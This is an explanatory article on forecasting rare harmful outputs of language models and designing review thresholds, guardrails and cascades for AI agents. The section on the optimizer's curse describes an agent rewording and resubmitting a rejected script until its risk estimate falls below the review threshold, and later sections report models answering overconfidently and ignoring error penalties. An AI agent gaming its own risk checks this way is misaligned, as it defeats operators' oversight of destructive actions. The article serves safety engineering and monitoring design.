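1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use, and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, find the fraction S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a smaller fraction, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

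Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives reasons to expect a straight line in the tails of many distributions. On such a line, each tenfold drop in the fraction of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold drop.

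| Fraction of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.0056 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.021 | forecast |

The developer should therefore expect the most dangerous of 100,000 queries in use to produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time. Small probabilities also add up across queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%.

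Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query, across all the test sizes they tried, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

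These forecasts are useful, but an error of a factor of ten could easily put an agent on the wrong side of its action threshold. Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce such errors by fine-tuning the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast.

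The method's main assumption is that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their requests or attackers adapt to the model. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Most of their tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same information in many other ways.

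In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to a given query. They drew answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Rewording a query without intent to trick the model could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a test that uses only one wording of each request can be very misleading.

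Another method narrows the search in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that made models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They kept the worst prompts from each round and generated similar ones for the next. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three rounds and a fifth of the final set cross the limit for extreme output, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. The estimates varied widely with how the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues say not to read them as the rate in real use.

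All three methods need far fewer cases than simple counting, which takes 23,025 harmless cases to certify a rate of one in 10,000 with 90% confidence. Extending a line saves cases by assuming something about the shape of the tail. A developer can test that assumption by hiding most of a large set of queries, making a forecast from the rest, and comparing it with the results on the hidden queries. If a language model simply estimates that an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of running a destructive command, there is no measurement behind the number and no stated assumption to test.

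A company could apply the same idea to its agent by running 1,000 past requests many times each on a copy of its systems. It could measure how often each request leads the agent to delete records, then forecast the worst case among the next 100,000 requests. The forecast would cover only the deletion, so the company would still need to estimate the chance that the backups also fail and how much harm losing the data would cause.

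## How much error can a decision rule absorb?

An estimate of a migration's risk only has to fall on the correct side of the action threshold. A large error may therefore leave the decision unchanged, but even a small one can lead to a harmful decision if it moves the estimate across the threshold.

### Errors near the threshold

Suppose a model's estimates are always ten times too low. For the migration, the loss is $50,000 and a review costs $25, so the action threshold is 25/50,000, or 0.0005.

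| True chance of failure | Model's estimate | Right action | Agent's action | Average cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.000002 | proceed | proceed | none |
| 0.0006 | 0.00006 | review | proceed | $5 |
| 0.004 | 0.0004 | review | proceed | $175 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | review | review | none |

The error reverses the decision only when the true probability is between 0.0005 and 0.005. If a review costs c and estimates are k times too low, wrongly skipping a review loses at most (k − 1) × c on average, or $225 for a tenfold error. If estimates are k times too high, a needless review wastes at most c × (1 − 1/k) on average, or $22.50 for a tenfold error. The maximum average loss from an underestimate is therefore k times that from an overestimate of the same size, which is a reason to lean towards high estimates.

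The same estimate can also be safe under one rule and unsafe under another. Suppose a script's true failure probability is 0.001, but the estimate is 0.0001. If a failure costs $50,000, the threshold for review is 0.0005, so the agent wrongly proceeds. On a test database where a failure costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.005 and proceeding is right. If a failure costs $1 million, the threshold is 0.000025, and even the low estimate triggers the review.

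An operator can add a safety margin if they know roughly how wrong the estimates can be. If past outcomes suggest that some estimates are ten times too low, the agent could ask for a review whenever the estimate is above 0.00005. When a script's estimate was accurate, the review wastes at most $22.50.

### The optimizer's curse

An agent often has several ways to do a task and picks the one with the lowest estimated harm. That pick is likely to be an action whose harm the model has underestimated, even if the model's estimates are right on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler and quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates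 averages 0.85, so the option picked is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

When a model estimates harm, underestimates are the dangerous errors. Suppose an agent has 20 ways to run a migration, each with a true expected harm of $100, and the model's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 3.

1. Write each estimate as $100 × 3^Z, where Z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two thirds of the estimates then fall between $33 and $300.
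2. All 20 actions are equally harmful, so the lowest estimate belongs to the action with the lowest Z.
3. The lowest of 20 independent draws from this bell curve averages −1.87.
4. The lowest estimate is therefore typically too low by a factor of 3^1.87, or about 7.8.

The agent estimates an expected harm of about $13, well under the $25 cost of a review, so it goes ahead without one. With three options the factor would be about 2.5, and with 100 it would be about 16. A single model's errors are usually correlated, which weakens the effect. If their correlation on the logarithmic scale were 0.8, the factor for 20 options would fall to 2.5, but any error shared by all the estimates would remain.

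An operator could miss this by checking all 20 estimates together, because they might look well calibrated overall. The actions the agent chose need a separate calibration check. Choosing the lowest estimate also favours the actions the model is worst at assessing, because their estimates vary most.

Retrying has the same effect. If an agent can reword a rejected script and resubmit it, each attempt gets a new estimate. With errors of this size, a script with a true expected harm of $100 has about a 10% chance of scoring below $25 on one attempt. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such score in 20 attempts is 89%. The operator could limit attempts, or have the program average the estimates for all versions of a script.

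Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It pulls each estimate towards what is normal for actions of that kind, and pulls harder when the estimates are noisy. On a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate is

m + w × (x − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where x is the logarithm of the model's estimate, m is the average logarithm of the true harm for such actions, τ is the standard deviation of those true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors. If all the actions are equally harmful, τ is 0, so w is 0 and every corrected estimate is $100. If true harms vary as much as the errors do, w is 0.5. An estimate of $13 then becomes √(13 × 100) = $36. That figure is a median, and the average, which the decision rule needs, is about $49. Either way, the agent now asks for a review.

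The correction depends on knowing the typical expected harm of such actions. If the company wrongly believed it was $10, the corrected average would be about $15 and the agent would proceed. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the curse causes less expected disappointment as the options' true values move further apart, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best.

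### Rejecting an action on the worst plausible theory

Averaging harm estimates across theories of how the world works can hide a danger that only one theory predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter rule. Its guardrail updates the probability of each theory as data arrive, and rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a chance of harm.

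To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that theory. Here are four invented theories about a migration.

| Theory | Probability | Share of running total | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script is sound | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
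| It slows the database | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.0002 |
| It clashes with another program | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| It interrupts a backup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The average chance of failure, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.00036. This is below 0.0005, so a rule based on the average would let the script run. With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and rejects the script because the chance of failure under the third is 0.002. With α at 0.2, it keeps only the first two theories and accepts the script.

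Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest estimate on the list can't be below the true chance of harm. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates from the beginning. It also assumes that the probabilities are calculated exactly, which is far from feasible for a realistic set of theories about a company's software.

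They tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each option's average reward depends on how many of its features match a hidden pattern. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the guardrail with one that used the average over theories and one that knew the true probabilities.

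With α near 1, the guardrail relied on little more than the single most probable theory, rarely rejected anything, and let the agent die often. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α in between, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

The theoretical guarantee applies only at cautious settings of α. With 1,024 equally likely hidden patterns, a 90% guarantee would need α below about 0.0001.

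Even with a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm in a high share of cases overall, but mostly for safer actions. Most worryingly, it usually underestimated harm for the actions that mattered most, those with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. An operator who measured only how often a guardrail overestimates harm could therefore miss its failures on dangerous actions.

A limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk either. There were many deaths even with the guardrail that used the true probabilities when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The migration's threshold has the same weakness, so a company that could not survive one failure would also need a limit on the total risk.

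Later work has extended the idea mostly in theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that another AI's output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a rule that withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining.

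*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for present-day agents, is simpler than a rule that weighs many theories. It uses a learned model to predict the result of the agent's next action and score both the immediate danger and the risk built up over earlier steps. The guardrail then allows the action, blocks it, or holds it. It holds an action when the evidence is weak or risk has accumulated, so a doubtful estimate leads to caution.

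### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

A cheaper way to tolerate errors is to let a fast model decide the easy cases and send the rest to a better one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the task of picking the better of two answers. The fast model, Jev, judged each pair in both orders, and the system averaged the probabilities. If Jev's confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair instead.

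| Test | Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 (%) | Cascade correct (%) | GPT-6 alone correct (%) | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated from stored answers | 1,610 | 31.5 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 41.4 |
| Live, on 510 of the same pairs | 510 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 57.2 |
| Live, on new tasks | 570 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 75.5 |

The 0.6-point loss in the first live test was not statistically significant, and the typical response time fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27. On the new tasks, Jev alone got only 76.1% right. The cascade still matched GPT-6, but it had to send nearly three quarters of the pairs on, so it saved much less money.

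In the new tests, Li and colleagues set the threshold cautiously, requiring a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to be within two points. In simulations, this method lost more than two points on new cases about 5% of the time, compared with about 45% for labeling 100 cases and taking the cheapest threshold whose measured loss was within two points.

A cascade can repair an error only if the first model is unsure and the second model gets the case right. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that the second model often gets the case wrong too. They had Jev and three inexpensive language models rate essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria, then compared the ratings with human ones. For Jev's 12 most confident errors in each of seven sets of texts, they checked the other three models' answers. Of these 252 answers, 242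 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent.

Stronger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of these errors. When Perplexity's Decider was the first model, the inexpensive models repeated 86.5% of its errors. Even when the researchers chose thresholds using the test answers, cascades that started with Jev and fell back on the inexpensive models beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points.

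Some of these "errors" may reflect disagreement among people. On the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The models may also have lacked the raters' unwritten conventions.

The second model helped more in Li and colleagues' study, especially where a judge had to work out an answer. On a set of hard questions in reasoning, mathematics and code, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors. But it offered almost no protection against errors in answers that Jev assigned a probability of 1. Across three benchmarks, there were 2,332 such answers, and 2.2% of them were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. The two models were either both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332.

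There is less evidence about passing cases to people. Of the 28 papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, only two describe sending uncertain cases to a human, and one of those did not test that step. A gate in front of an agent depends on deciding whether to act at all, and the review also found that models had more trouble with this than with choosing among actions.

### Whether models defer more when mistakes cost more

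An operator could skip the calculation and simply tell the agent how costly a mistake would be, leaving it to decide when to ask for help. Tests of this approach have gone badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions they could either answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ that ranged up to 100. A model that is right with probability p should answer only if

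p − λ(1 − p) ≥ 0, that is, if p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The required confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. The table shows scores on a very hard exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty.

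| Model | Average stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when the formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The formula helped every model, but all of them still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Moving the threshold into ordinary code fixes the models' failure to respond to the penalty, but not their overconfident estimates.

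Language models can calculate expected value, but they don't always do so when deciding whether to answer a question. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* tested three models from 2024 on science questions where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best policy was never to answer. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When the same choice was presented as a gamble on which of four boxes held a prize, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. Expected-value calculations appeared in 4 of 100 samples of the models' reasoning on the science questions, compared with 95 of 100 on the gamble. Asking for an answer, a confidence estimate and a decision in separate requests improved the scores, but asking for all three in one request did not reliably do so.

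A high rate of deferral can also mislead an operator. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave 12 versions of small open models a confidence threshold below which they should not answer. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, so the models were responding mainly to the wording. They barely used the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

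*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) links models' confidence to their decisions to abstain, and Moon cites evidence that large models abstain more as the stated confidence threshold rises. But they don't apply the threshold accurately. In one study Moon cites, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Code can at least apply a threshold consistently, but it needs good probabilities for the task at hand. Moon recalibrated the models' probabilities on one set of trivia questions, then applied thresholds to the recalibrated probabilities on another set. At a threshold of 75%, this did worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain". All these studies used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave before running a command.

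### Rules that let an estimate only add reviews

A company can limit the damage from bad estimates by making their effect one-way. Fixed rules say which actions always need a review, and the model's estimate can add to that list but never remove anything from it:

review if the fixed rules require it, or if the estimated expected harm is above the threshold.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that limits enforced by code are a practical way to give cautious businesses the guarantees they need. A one-way rule keeps those limits in place whatever the model returns. If an error or an attacker makes an estimate a thousand times too low, the company is no worse off than with the fixed rules alone. The NEXUS monitor used its risk score this way, turning some requests for confirmation into blocks.

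The drawback is more reviews, most of them unnecessary. Suppose a company runs 520 migrations a year and its rules require an engineer to review 52 of them. If the model flags 94 of the other 468, the extra reviews cost $2,350 a year. The company recovers that money if they prevent one $50,000 failure about every 21 years. The most the extra reviews could cost is $11,700 a year, if the model flagged all 468.

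At this threshold, most reviews will find nothing even if the estimates are perfect. Among scripts that fail once in 2,000 runs, 1,999 of every 2,000 reviews are unnecessary. The cascade from Jev to GPT-6 had a milder form of the same problem. It sent 31.5% of the 1,610 pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those Jev got wrong, but Jev had already been right on about three quarters of the pairs it sent. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's rechecks, but an engineer who almost never finds a fault may start approving scripts without reading them, and the reviews would then prevent fewer failures than the calculation assumes.

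A one-way rule also prevents the company from saving money by using estimates to waive reviews. If 40 of the 52 listed migrations are very safe, the company spends $1,000 a year checking them, however low the estimates are. People can still use the company's records to shorten the list.

Finally, a one-way rule depends on waiting being safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that a threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining has its own risks. Suppose the migration closes a security hole that costs the company an expected $100 a day, and a review takes two days. The review then costs $225 instead of $25, and the threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.0045. For such migrations, a rule that can only add delay may do more harm than it prevents.
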